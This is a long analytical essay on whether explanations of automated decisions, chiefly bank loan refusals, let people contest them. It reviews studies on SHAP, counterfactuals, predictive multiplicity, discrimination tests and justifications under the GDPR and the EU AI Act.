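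Later work has made honest selection easier to catch. Shanklin and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a test publish and justify its full specification. A lender that had to fix its reference before seeing any applications could not pick the most convenient one for each complaint. But it could still pick the one that suited it best on average, so ideally a regulator would choose it. An auditor looking for deliberate deception would also need to access the model and test it on realistic cases that the lender had not chosen.

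### What legal experts made of explanations

None of these measures involves a reader. According to a 2023 survey cited in *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), researchers evaluate only about one in five explanation methods with user studies. State and colleagues asked legal experts whether standard explanations of a credit refusal would satisfy the GDPR.

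The researchers contacted about thirty specialists in European data protection and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. The experts acted as a bank's in-house legal consultant. The bank used a random forest trained on German credit records and refused any applicant with a risk score of 0.5 or more. The model was right in about 82 per cent of test cases.

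Every participant saw a SHAP chart of which inputs mattered most across all customers. Each also saw two of three explanations of a single refusal: a SHAP chart for that customer, a table of counterfactuals from the program DiCE, and a pair of if-then rules from the program LORE, one for the actual decision and one for the opposite. They judged each explanation twice, once for a customer the model had correctly classed as high-risk and once for a customer it had wrongly classed as high-risk.

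The general SHAP chart did worst. The experts found it hard to understand and inadequate for contesting a decision, and one wrote that it did not seem possible to "build up a coherent argument" from it alone. The experts were evenly split on whether the individual SHAP chart would let a customer contest the refusal. One pointed out that customers would at least "know where to further inquire", but most thought the individual chart inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair.

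Counterfactuals did slightly better. A small majority thought them suitable for contesting a decision, though not for checking whether it was lawful. One expert called them "great to make a customer happy" because they tell people how to improve their chances, but could not see how they would help assess the risk of discrimination. Opinions of the if-then rules ranged from "hardly helpful" to "more clear and understandable" than the alternatives.

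Two of the experts interviewed argued strongly for adding a justification to the account of how the model worked. Another replied, in effect, that this asks too much of an explanation, which is usually meant to help people understand causes, not to establish lawfulness.

These results suggest how some lawyers think, but they don't measure how well each method works. Only four people judged the if-then rules, and only six judged the counterfactuals. Presentation also affected the answers, because several experts disliked the charts and asked for plain text. A lawyer who can't read a SHAP chart might understand the same numbers in a sentence. However, better wording would not answer the complaint about lawfulness, because neither a list of contributions nor a counterfactual includes the legal rule to compare the decision with.

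In the questionnaire, the experts saw no conflict of interest between the bank and its customers over the explanations, although some did in the interviews. The questionnaire result may partly reflect the design, in which the experts answered as the bank's own adviser and the scenario assumed that the bank was truthful and had volunteered the explanation. The scenario therefore left out the situation that worried Bordt and colleagues.

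### Is trust a sign of a good explanation?

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin studied people without legal training. They asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI, according to a November 2026 ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

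Both kinds of explanation increased trust. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. Even with an explanation, the average participant was still slightly inclined to appeal.

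The researchers found that explanations worked mainly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the court's willingness to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains. This would fit the research on empty justifications that Wasserman Rozen and her co-authors cite.

Whether a fall in appeals is a success depends on which appeals disappear. Suppose that 80 of 100 rulings are right, and that 60 per cent of losing parties appeal whether the ruling is right or wrong. Twelve of the 20 wrong rulings then reach a higher court. If explanations reduce the appeal rate to 40 per cent for both kinds of ruling, only eight do. A good explanation would lead to fewer appeals against the right rulings and more against the wrong ones. To test for this effect, researchers would have to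 give some participants a right ruling and others a wrong one, and compare how often each group wanted to appeal. The reported results compare only the kinds of explanation.

Trust also depends on whether an explanation matches what people already believe. Fresz and colleagues call this property coherence and distinguish it from correctness. An applicant would readily believe that the bank had refused her because of her income, even if the model had barely used it. If the bank accurately told her that the month of her application had counted against her, she might find the explanation absurd and trust the bank less.

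Trust may still have some value of its own. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) use utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories of justice to work out what a right to explanation should give people whose cases involve AI. On a relational view, a court owes respectful treatment to everyone who appears before it, so the Dublin results would count in favour of explaining. On a utilitarian view, the value of those results would depend on how many wrong rulings went unchallenged as a result. On either view, trust would not be evidence that an explanation is accurate.

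### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Companies that must comply with the EU AI Act want to know which explanation method to use. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) scores ten methods from 0 to 1 on each of three sets of duties in the Act, one of which is the Article 86 duty to explain individual decisions.

They first read the Act and decided which properties each set of duties calls for. For Article 86, they concluded that an explanation must include every input that influenced the output and no others, stay stable when the inputs change slightly, and be short. It must also offer partial protection against manipulation. They then rated each method from 1 to 5 on every property, using ChatGPT to draft the ratings and changing all of them after reviewing the literature. The final score is a weighted average,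 in which a mandatory property counts fully and a partly required one counts half.

SHAP scored highest for Article 86, at 0.80. This is the average of its scores in three categories: 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for stability and resistance to manipulation (4 out of 5 on each), and 0.6 for brevity (3 out of 5). Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, was next with 0.68. LIME would get only 0.40 by the same formula, mainly because small changes in its random sampling can alter its explanations.

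The paper also reports that the rankings stayed the same when the weights were raised or lowered by up to 0.2. But the ratings are less certain than the weights. If SHAP had received 3 out of 5 for faithfulness instead of 5, its score would have dropped to 0.67 and Anchors would have come first.

There are grounds for such a cut. The full marks apply to exact Shapley values, but the software usually has to estimate them, and the authors accept that estimates can be less faithful. SHAP also did poorly in the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues. The 4 for resistance to manipulation also seems too high, since people can build deceptive models that exploit the way SHAP mixes inputs. If Shanklin and colleagues are right, no method has a single level of faithfulness to rate, because faithfulness depends on the claims in its explanations.

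Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only as comparisons among the ten methods. Such comparisons can help a company shortlist methods, and they make the researchers' reading of the Act explicit enough for a lawyer to dispute. A lawyer could object, for instance, that none of the properties requires an explanation to mention the bank's cut-off, which is surely one of the "main elements" that Article 86 covers. A company could therefore choose the top-scoring method, apply it perfectly and still omit something the article requires.

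### What every test takes as given

Sovrano and colleagues point out that an explanation that accurately shows a model discriminating counts as faithful. By that standard, the Finnish lender's table of points would have been an almost ideal explanation, even though the practice it explained was unlawful.

Faithfulness measures also do not check whether the person's data is accurate. If an applicant's file contains a stranger's missed payment, the tests compare the model's score for that file with its scores for altered versions of it. An explanation that correctly reported how much the missed payment affected the score would pass all of them, even though the applicant never missed a payment.

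Most of the studies of readers share this limitation. State and colleagues included a customer whom the model had wrongly classed as high-risk, to see whether lawyers would judge the explanations differently. The lawyers' answers hardly changed. One expert reasoned that the customer needs the same information whether the refusal was right or wrong, because what matters is how the model works. That is a sensible view of what a bank should disclose, since the bank does not know in advance which refusals are mistakes. But it also means that experts can give an explanation the same marks whether the refusal was sound or mistaken.

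## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

An applicant who suspects a bank was wrong to refuse her a loan has to compare its decision with the one it should have made. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves, but Wachter and colleagues read it as not obliging companies to reveal which records mattered most, so she might have to check tens of thousands of entries. They thought a counterfactual could help her start. If the bank tells her that a higher income would have got her the loan, she knows to check the income figure and can object if it is out of date or omits a second job, even if she doesn't know why the model uses income.

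They added that the value of an explanation depends on what happens after the complaint. If an employee decides the case afresh and ignores the software, an explanation of the software's decision makes no practical difference. The explanation helps if the bank reruns the model or considers its score again.

Selbst and Barocas (2018) note in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that Wachter and colleagues' only example of a successful challenge involved inaccurate or missing data. But an applicant may accept every figure in her file and still believe that the bank misjudged her. Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König conclude in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the standard explanations are not enough for her to prove it.

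### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

Suppose a bank lends only to people who are more than 90 per cent likely to repay. A thousand applicants have identical figures, and the bank correctly estimates that each has an 85 per cent chance of repaying, so it refuses them all. Each refusal is right given the bank's data and the risk it accepts, but 850 of the applicants would have repaid.

Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct if it is right about the person, as when a bank lends to someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. They call it epistemically correct if it is right on the data, meaning that it follows from the bank's cut-off and the true probability of repayment for someone with those figures. The 850 refusals were right on the data, but those applicants would have repaid. A decision can also be wrong on the data because the model estimates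 the probability badly or the file contains errors.

Both standards judge the bank by its own aims, so the bank can hardly object to them in a negotiation. That matters because most disputes never reach a court. But an applicant who thinks a 90 per cent cut-off is too strict would need a different argument.

### An error somewhere nearby

People often hope to catch a model's mistakes by comparing an explanation with what they already know. Selbst and Barocas say that people usually rely on intuition to evaluate a model from its explanation, but they are wary of it. They give the example of a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures. While writing about it, they disagreed over which animal had the snow behind it, and they concluded that the opposite story would have been just as convincing. Intuition is also little help when a pattern is merely strange. They cite a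 finding that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs, which could be a sign of something relevant or a coincidence.

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the applicant's intuition is true and work out what would follow. They pair three common intuitions with three kinds of explanation.

| True intuition | Conflicting explanation | What the conflict proves |
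|---|---|---|
| Very similar people should get the same decision | A counterfactual shows that someone almost identical would get the opposite decision | Some decision nearby is wrong on the data |
| A higher income never makes repayment less likely | LIME gives income a negative weight | Some probability estimate nearby is wrong |
| Certain facts are enough to justify a loan | Anchors finds a rule under which the model refuses nearly everyone nearby, including people with those facts | Some decision nearby is wrong on the data |

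"Nearby" means among people whose figures are close to the applicant's. The LIME result also requires the fitted line to match the model closely, and the Anchors result requires enough overlap between the two rules.

They found such conflicts in a decision tree trained on German credit records. The tree refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave loan size a positive weight. The tree, which the researchers had deliberately allowed to grow too complex, was clearly flawed. It was right in 68 per cent of test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been right in about 70 per cent.

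But a conflict of this kind does not show that the refusal was the mistake. The table adapts the paper's counterexamples and adds applicant D. The bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50 per cent. If an applicant's true chance is below 50 per cent, the bank's model doubles it. Otherwise, the model doubles the applicant's chance of default and reports the result as the chance of repayment.

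| Applicant | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Right decision on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| B | 26% | 52% | Lend | Refuse |
| C | 60% | 80% | Lend | Lend |
| D | 80% | 40% | Refuse | Lend |

Suppose A is refused a loan and learns from a counterfactual that someone like B would get one. She is right that the bank should treat them alike and that the model has made a mistake, but the mistake was lending to B. If the bank corrected that mistake, A would still have no loan and B would lose his.

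LIME also fails to distinguish the right decision from the wrong one in the cases of C and D. For both, the model's estimate falls by two points for every point that the true chance rises, so LIME reports the same perverse slope, even though the bank was right to lend to C and wrong to refuse D.

A lacks evidence about which of the two decisions was wrong. If the bank's records showed that borrowers like B nearly always repaid, the same counterfactual would be a strong argument for A. Freiesleben and colleagues mention that a bank could compare an applicant with real people instead of invented ones, though this would raise privacy concerns.

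Their treatment of Anchors is less convincing. The counterexample relies on the intuition that the bank should refuse anyone below 50 per cent, but the applicant is at 55 per cent, so the intuition doesn't apply to her. If a true rule about sufficient reasons did cover an applicant and called for the opposite decision, the bank's decision would be wrong, and she wouldn't need Anchors to prove it. Such a rule is hard to find in practice, because even a very high salary may not be a sufficient reason to approve an applicant who also has large debts.

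The paper's theorems do not cover Shapley values, so they cannot be cited as results about SHAP. In a footnote, the authors reject one version of Shapley values because it relies heavily on the model's predictions for cases far from the person, and so cannot reliably detect even an inaccurate estimate nearby. They expect other explanation methods to fall short too, but have not proved it. Their prediction seems likely to be right, since "card use −90" would be the same however the bank's rule treated card use between 40 and 60 per cent.

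### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: predictive multiplicity, wrong input data and overlooked facts.

Predictive multiplicity arises because developers make many choices that the data do not determine, including arbitrary ones such as the random numbers used to start training. Other choices would have produced models that were just as accurate overall but treated some people differently.

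Suppose the bank trains 100 such models on the same records, and 35 of them would approve the applicant. Only one decision can be right on the data. If the bank should lend, 65 models are wrong about her, and if it should refuse, 35 are wrong. At least 35 of the 100 are therefore wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 35 per cent chance of misjudging her. In general, if *a* is the share of models that would approve her,

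$$P(\text{a randomly chosen model is wrong about her}) \geq \min(a,\,1-a)$$

The bank has already chosen one of the 65 models that refuse her, and if refusing is right, none of those 65 is wrong about her. We can therefore conclude that her refusal had a 35 per cent chance of being mistaken only if we also assume that each of the 100 models is equally likely to be right in her case. That assumption is natural if nothing favours any of them, but it does not follow from their being equally accurate on average.

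The extra assumption also shows a limitation of the formula. If 65 models would approve her and the bank uses one of the 35 that would refuse her, the formula still gives 35 per cent. But if each model has equal weight, the chance that the refusal was mistaken is 65 per cent, which gives her a much stronger complaint.

A 35 per cent chance of error is a good reason to review the refusal, but the refusal is still more likely to be right than wrong. The bank's next step should depend on why the models disagree. If all their estimates are between 88 and 92 per cent, she is a borderline case, and any cut-off will produce some borderline cases. If they range from 50 to 99 per cent, the bank knows very little about people like her and should find out more before it refuses.

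The argument assumes that her recorded data are correct, that the models are a random sample from one development process, and that the bank has no good reason to prefer its own model. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose reporting this minority share for each person as a "conflict ratio". Their experiments include any model whose accuracy is within ten percentage points of the best. The best model for predicting employment from American survey data was right about 78 per cent of the time, so a model that was right 68 per cent of the time would also count. A bank could fairly reply that the weaker model has less support.

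Their experiments also show how much the measured conflict depends on how someone builds the set of models. They created artificial data in which half the cases were coin tosses, so good models ought to split evenly on them. When 10,000 decision trees were trained on the same sample, they behaved alike even on the coin tosses, and the measured conflict was much too low. Just 200 trees trained on varied resamples of the data gave a good approximation. A bank that wanted to report little disagreement could therefore train all its models on the same data.

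Headline figures can overstate how much competing models disagree. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) counted everyone about whom at least one competing model disagreed. For predictions of violent reoffending, with models whose performance differed by no more than one percentage point, this was 72.9 per cent of African-Americans and 37.2 per cent of white people. The gap between the groups is troubling, but for a person counted because of a single model, the bound could be close to zero. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) likewise concludes that predictive multiplicity may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because many different models can make largely the same predictions.

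A bank can sometimes settle the disagreement with data on past borrowers. Suppose one model gives 1,000 of them an average 95 per cent chance of repaying, another gives them 85 per cent, and 940 repaid. The second model was too pessimistic about this group, so the bank can raise that model's estimates for them. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that repeating this step improves the models until they no longer disagree substantially. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes how the procedure finds the groups to correct.

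On this view, if two models often disagree, nobody has finished checking them, so they are not equally supported. An applicant could reasonably ask whether the bank had finished this check. But the check needs data on a large group of people, so it cannot settle a disagreement about one unusual applicant. Lenders also have repayment records only for the people they approved, who may differ from those they refused.

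A simpler remedy is to let several models vote and withhold an automatic decision when they are split. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that this reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy in medicine. A bank could pass the split cases to a loan officer, so the applicant would have her application reviewed without having to discover the disagreement herself.

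### Wrong data and missing facts

An applicant has a more straightforward case when the input data are wrong. Suppose half the balance on her credit card file belongs to a stranger, so she has really used 30 per cent of her limit, not 60. Under the bank's rule, her corrected score is exactly 450, and she should have got the loan. The bank could deny this only by questioning its own rule. If her true figure were 40 per cent, her score would be 420, and the refusal would stand even though the file was wrong.

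She needs to see her data and learn what the model would do with the correct figures to find out whether an error mattered. Freiesleben and colleagues call this what-if access and say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to it. A counterfactual gives her one what-if answer, which is useful if it happens to concern the figure that is wrong.

Overlooked facts are those the model never took into account. A student flagged by cheating-detection software can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A refused loan applicant might show a signed contract for a better job. The bank's refusal may have been right given the data it held but wrong given the contract as well. Such evidence comes closest to showing that the bank was wrong about her, since nobody can observe in advance whether she will repay.

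The underlying principle is that a belief should rest on all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that, with exact probabilities, using more facts never increases the expected number of decisions that are wrong about the person. The result holds for a cut-off of 50 per cent but can fail for a stricter one. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a 92 per cent chance of repaying and the cut-off is 90 per cent. The bank lends to them all and 80 default, so it makes 80 mistakes. A new fact then divides the applicants into 500 with a 95 per cent chance of repaying and 500 with an 89 per cent chance. The bank now makes 25 bad loans and refuses 445 people who would have repaid, a total of 470 mistakes.

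The new fact still helps the bank. A 90 per cent cut-off makes sense if a default costs nine times what a good loan earns. Taking the earnings on a good loan as one unit, mistakes cost the bank 720 units before the new fact and 670 after. Hearing new evidence is therefore justified if mistakes are weighed by their cost to the bank, but applicants as a group may face more wrongful refusals.

In practice, the bank also usually has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade someone that the contract makes enough difference. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to end in negotiation. They think the bank should be most willing to listen when its model predicts poorly or its prediction for her is uncertain.

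### Asking the model questions

Huang and Grote set a lower standard. They define contestability as giving a person information she can use to demand that a decision be revoked, reviewed, corrected or rerun. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error. Showing that a nearly identical applicant would get the opposite decision might meet that standard. But as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, most models make errors somewhere, so if an error on any similar case were enough, nearly everyone could demand a review.

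Huang and Grote ask which failures a counterfactual would reveal. In one example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her the debt-to-income ratio it would have approved, she can see that her actual ratio is already lower. But a program that searches for the smallest change might instead report that a larger deposit would have been enough. Huang and Grote conclude that it is easier and more reliable to show people their records and ask whether they are correct. That seems right for a short file. For a file with thousands of entries, Wachter and colleagues' argument still has some force, because identifying the influential entries would save a lot of checking.

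In another example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his diet. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern does not apply to him. His argument depends on this overlooked fact, which the counterfactual helped him recognise as relevant. He also had to know a good deal about nutrition and his illness, which many patients would not.

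Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own counterfactuals and query the model a limited number of times, since no program can determine in advance which counterfactual a person needs. Letting people choose would also stop institutions from selecting only the explanations that suit them. The limit on queries protects privacy and makes the model harder to copy. It would have to be very strict for a rule as simple as the bank's, since three queries could reveal the points for each input.

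People would also have to decide how to use their queries, for example whether to test their strongest suspicion first or ask about different subjects. Huang and Grote suggest that a case worker who knows the model and earlier disputes could advise them, as a doctor knows what to ask a patient with an unexplained headache. They accept that case workers would be expensive and that people who are already well off might be best able to use what they learned to game the system.

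Selbst and Barocas also worry about interactive tools such as credit-score simulators. People who try a few changes tend to infer that each input has its own steady effect, and they may feel satisfied without understanding the model. The bank's rule could easily mislead them. Cutting card use from 60 to 59 per cent adds 3 points, as does cutting it from 59 to 58, but cutting it from 51 to 50 adds 63 because the penalty disappears.

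This is a good reason not to treat a few queries as an account of how the model works, but it matters less when someone has a specific correction to test. For example, if an applicant's score was calculated using a stranger's balance, she needs only one query to find out what it would be with her own.

### Exposing an unlawful factor

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately exclude discrimination because a decision can be correct given the data and still be unlawful. A person alleging discrimination doesn't have to show that the model misjudged the chance of repayment. In the Finnish case, a true description of the scoring system was powerful evidence.

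Huang and Grote think a single counterfactual can be enough to show that a decision was wrong. If a job applicant would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has grounds to demand that the employer revoke its decision. They think he has these grounds even if a smaller change, such as an extra year of experience, would also have got him the interview. A program designed to give useful advice would probably never report the counterfactual about race.

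Testing traits one at a time may not be enough either. A model might reject a Black woman who would also have been rejected as a white woman or a Black man, but accepted as a white man. Testing every combination of changes takes three checks for two traits and 31 for five.

In other cases, the explanation alone is not enough to show that the decision was wrong. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, lost job opportunities because of his results in personality tests. Showing that a better result would have got him an interview would help him, but he would also have to show that his illness had lowered his result and was not relevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs as evidence for the last point.

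A feature attribution can also expose an unlawful factor. Marginal Shapley values, if calculated exactly, give zero to any input that the model never uses, so a non-zero value for gender proves that the model uses it. But a value of zero does not prove that the model ignores gender. Suppose a lender gives men with long credit histories 20 points more than similar women, and men with short histories 20 points fewer. A man with a short history scores 440, and the baseline is a woman with a long history. Switching gender before history adds 20 points, and switching it afterwards subtracts 20. The Shapley value averages these two changes, so it is zero for gender. Yet as a woman with the same history, he would have scored 460, enough for a loan at a cut-off of 450.

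The same lender might approve men and women at equal rates overall, because gains for some men offset losses for others. Huang and Grote observe that a person can have a valid complaint of discrimination even when a model performs similarly across groups. This man would have one, and he would find the evidence by querying the model about his own case, not by reading his list of attributions.

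## What further justification does an automated decision need?

Suppose the applicant has checked everything she can. Her file contains only her own records, the software followed the bank's rule, and she has found no unlawful factor through her queries. She has no evidence of a mistake, but the bank still hasn't justified refusing her. Several authors have proposed what such a justification should contain. They disagree mainly about whether it must explain how the model works.

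### Trusting a model that nobody has explained

Babic and colleagues think it can, provided the model is reliable and someone can give good normative reasons for its results. They illustrate this with two medical cases loosely based on real systems.

In one case, a neural network uses health records to predict when a patient will die. The hospital has to decide whether to tell patients the network's predictions. That decision depends on their dignity and autonomy and on how much the news might disrupt their lives. Explaining how the network reached its prediction would not settle the question. In the other case, Tom, the patient low in the kidney queue, needs a moral argument about his place in it. The argument would be based on how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health he and the other patients could expect to gain. It might also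 rule out some considerations, such as race or religion.

Babic and colleagues then imagine a queue of 100 patients, with 50 white patients in their fifties ahead of 50 Black patients in their twenties. They find this hard to justify but consider one defence, that the hospital drew lots. People who accept a lottery as fair might have to accept its result. However, a fair lottery would put all the white patients first only about once in 10<sup>29</sup> draws, so anyone who heard this defence should doubt that the hospital held one. Even a purely procedural justification needs evidence that the institution followed the procedure.

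Babic and colleagues' example of a flu outbreak has a similar gap. A hospital treats the sickest patients first and finds that it turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may still be defensible if the white patients are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. Someone has to investigate the measure to find out which is true. The investigation concerns groups, so Babic and colleagues can still say that nobody needs an attribution for each patient. But the hospital cannot justify its results without knowing something about how its system behaves.

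They also compare justifying an automated decision to hearing an appeal. An American appeals court usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and reviews the judge's stated reasons, even if it suspects that she had other motives. The comparison supports judging a decision by its stated reasons, but a trial judge has already written an opinion on the case. When a bank's software turns down a thousand people overnight, someone still has to write the reasons before anyone can review them.

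Babic and colleagues leave open how often institutions should have to justify their decisions. They think that justifying every prediction in high-speed share trading would make no sense, but that a patient competing for scarce medical care may have a right to a justification. For decisions in between, they suggest that institutions could provide one on request.

### Reasons for one person's refusal

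A bank that defends refusing a loan by saying its model is accurate could have defended approving it in the same way. The model's accuracy is a reason to follow its output, whatever the output is, so it doesn't identify anything about the applicant that counts against lending to her. The philosopher Dishaw holds that an individual decision needs its own reasons.

A bank that uses a points rule can meet that demand by citing the rule and the applicant's figures. If it uses a neural network instead, it can cite the applicant's score and the cut-off, but it can't say what about her finances produced the score without investigating further.

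In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases such a right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know enough about how an institution treats them to represent their own interests to it. If the applicant doesn't know that the bank penalises short credit histories, for example, she cannot plan around the penalty or object to it. Trusting the bank would not let her do either, even if her trust were well founded.

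Babic and colleagues could reply that she would learn about the penalty if she requested a justification. But the justification would then have to include the rule and the facts to which the bank applied it, which is most of what people ordinarily mean by an explanation. Vredenburgh is also less interested in a model's inner workings than the phrase "right to explanation" might suggest. Kolarova and Schmude cite her observation that even when people make the decisions, those affected rarely care about the decision-maker's exact thought process and instead want to know whether the decision is defensible in terms of norms, values and legitimate goals.

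Górski proposes a structure that lawyers would recognise, in which a justification should set out the facts of the case and the applicable legal and contractual provisions, then join them in an argument that both the customer and a supervisor can follow. He compares a bank that buys a credit score to a court that commissions an expert. Polish judges rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but a judge cannot justify a ruling just by citing the expert's conclusion. Similarly, the bank would have to explain why the score was relevant and what followed from it under its lending terms.

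Górski reads the Consumer Credit Directive broadly, as already requiring this, because the directive covers the effects of automated processing as well as its logic. He also relies on guidelines, endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, under which a company should explain why it considers the data pertinent and why the resulting profile is relevant to the decision. His reading is generous, since a lender can describe what effect a score had without defending its use. But his proposal is a good description of what a refusal letter should contain.

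Kolarova and Schmude offer four principles for writing justifications. A justification should be normative, describing the values and intentions behind the system. It should be argumentative, presenting more than one point of view, and challengeable, inviting the reader to disagree. It should also be relational, suited to the relationship between the institution and the reader.

Kolarova and Schmude's examples concern a system that Austria's public employment service planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability. One sheet asks whether a wrong rating could harm people and gives arguments on both sides, which a jobseeker could use or dispute. The other only lists the ethical principles that the institution said had guided the system's development. Kolarova and Schmude suggest that a further sheet could report whether the system met those principles in practice. A jobseeker with a complaint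 would probably need that further sheet most.

### Could the justification be a cover story?

A good lawyer could write a defence of every refusal a bank makes without looking at the bank's model. Kolarova and Schmude acknowledge that a justification without a supporting explanation can satisfy its reader while the system discriminates. People also more readily accept arguments that confirm what they already believe.

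Babic and colleagues agree that institutions can produce false justifications, but argue that requiring a justification still checks an institution's power, because the institution has to commit itself to a claim that others can examine. If a hospital says that it treated the poorest patients first, people can ask whether that was the right policy and whether the hospital followed it. This argument works only for claims specific enough to check, unlike "We considered your application carefully."

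Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer have proposed a system that tests decisions against stated norms. Suppose the bank promises not to refuse anyone who has never missed a payment and whose repayments would take less than a tenth of her income. A program could search the bank's refusals for people who meet both conditions, and nobody would need to know how the model works to run it. If the applicant were among them, the bank would have to lend to her or give a reason that overrides its promise.

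But a decision can comply with every stated norm and still result from a factor that none of them mentions. Suppose a lender's only norm concerns income, and a customer whose income is too low under that norm also loses points for his mother tongue. The test would find nothing wrong. To discover the language penalty, someone would have to check which inputs changed the score, by reading the rule, querying the model or calculating attributions.

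The best answer to the cover-story objection is therefore to require both kinds of statement. Kolarova and Schmude reach the same conclusion. In their approach, an institution first states the goals of its decision and then produces records to show that it acted on them. An attribution could be one of those records.

### A full justification for the refused applicant

The table lists what the bank in the running example would have to show, with invented evidence, and marks where an attribution would help.

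| What the bank must show | What it could tell her | What an attribution adds |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are lawful and relevant | Income, card use and credit history help to predict repayment, and the law permits their use | Evidence of whether any other input affected her score |
| The data are correct | Her three figures, where each came from and how to correct it | A suggestion of which figure to check first |
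| The predictions are accurate | Of 400 past borrowers with similar scores, 312 repaid | Nothing |
| The cut-off is defensible | The bank loses money if fewer than 90 per cent of borrowers repay | Nothing |
| The rule does not discriminate | How approvals and errors compare across groups | Averaged over many people, a clue to which inputs produce a gap |
| Someone considered her circumstances | What the bank made of any facts that the rule ignores | A comparison between those facts and what lowered her score |
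| She can have the decision reviewed | Who can reverse it and how to reach them | A starting point for the reviewer |

The first row shows a fault in the bank's rule. Górski quotes Article 18(3) of the directive, under which a lender must assess a consumer on relevant and accurate information about her income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The bank's rule leaves out expenses. A 22-year-old who lives rent-free with her parents gets the same points for income as someone with the same salary who supports three children. An attribution could not reveal the omission, because it divides the score only among the inputs the rule uses. The bank would have to change the rule or have an employee compare the applicant's income with her spending.

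Showing that the rule predicts accurately is harder, because the bank has no repayment records for people it refuses. Suppose, however, that it had a lower cut-off until last year and lent to 400 people who scored between 290 and 310. Of these, 312 repaid, or 78 per cent. If the bank earns 300 euros on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 2,700 on one that she doesn't, its average result per loan is

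$$0.78 \times 300 - 0.22 \times 2700 = -360 \text{ euros.}$$

The bank breaks even when 90 per cent of borrowers repay, since 0.9 × 300 equals 0.1 × 2,700. If people who score about 450 repay at that rate, the bank has an argument for its cut-off. In making it, the bank also admits that more than three-quarters of people with scores like hers would have repaid. She could answer that the 400 loans date from a recession, or that the bank would lose less if it offered her a smaller loan. She would be unlikely to think of either objection from reading "card use −90".

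A public body could not use this argument. A benefits office does not profit from correct decisions, and a wrong refusal harms the claimant far more than it harms the office. The office would have to justify its cut-off by explaining the purpose of the benefit and how it weighs wrongful refusals against wrongful payments.

The discrimination check should include the bank's 60-point penalty, which probably falls mostly on young people. The bank could test whether the penalty improves its predictions, and whether it improves them equally for younger and older borrowers. If the penalty failed the test, the bank should remove it, but this applicant would still score only 360. The bank should tell her this, or she might spend months fighting a penalty that made no difference to her refusal.

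This need not be expensive, because the evidence on inputs, accuracy, the cut-off and discrimination is largely the same for every customer. The bank can prepare it once and update it when the model changes. It should do so whether or not a customer complains. Kolarova and Schmude argue that governing institutions, not the people affected, should be responsible for establishing that automated decisions are legitimate. They point to cookie notices, which made internet users responsible for protecting their own privacy and led many to waive their rights.

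The refusal still needs a justification that addresses her case. An employee with the authority to reverse it would have to look at her figures, hear what she has to say and record why it did or did not change the result. If she produced a contract for a better job, the employee could not dismiss it on the grounds that the rule makes no provision for it.

### Rules simple enough to publish

Much of this work is easier if the model is simple. In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She argued that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation could replace the model. She also argued that when the data are meaningful and well organised, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones.

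Babic and colleagues favour simple models where they work, but warn that a simple model as accurate as a complex one can be hard to find and may not exist. They consider the problem worst for images, text and other high-dimensional data. A credit file is mostly a short table of financial facts, so lending is one of the fields where their objection is weakest.

Germany is now trying this on a large scale. On 17 March 2026, the credit bureau SCHUFA launched a new score, which it describes as the sum of the points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. SCHUFA says that cutting the number of scores and criteria made it possible for people to calculate the score by hand from their own data, without statistical expertise. In the first five weeks, more than 900,000 new users registered with the bureau and its subsidiary bonify (SCHUFA, 2026).

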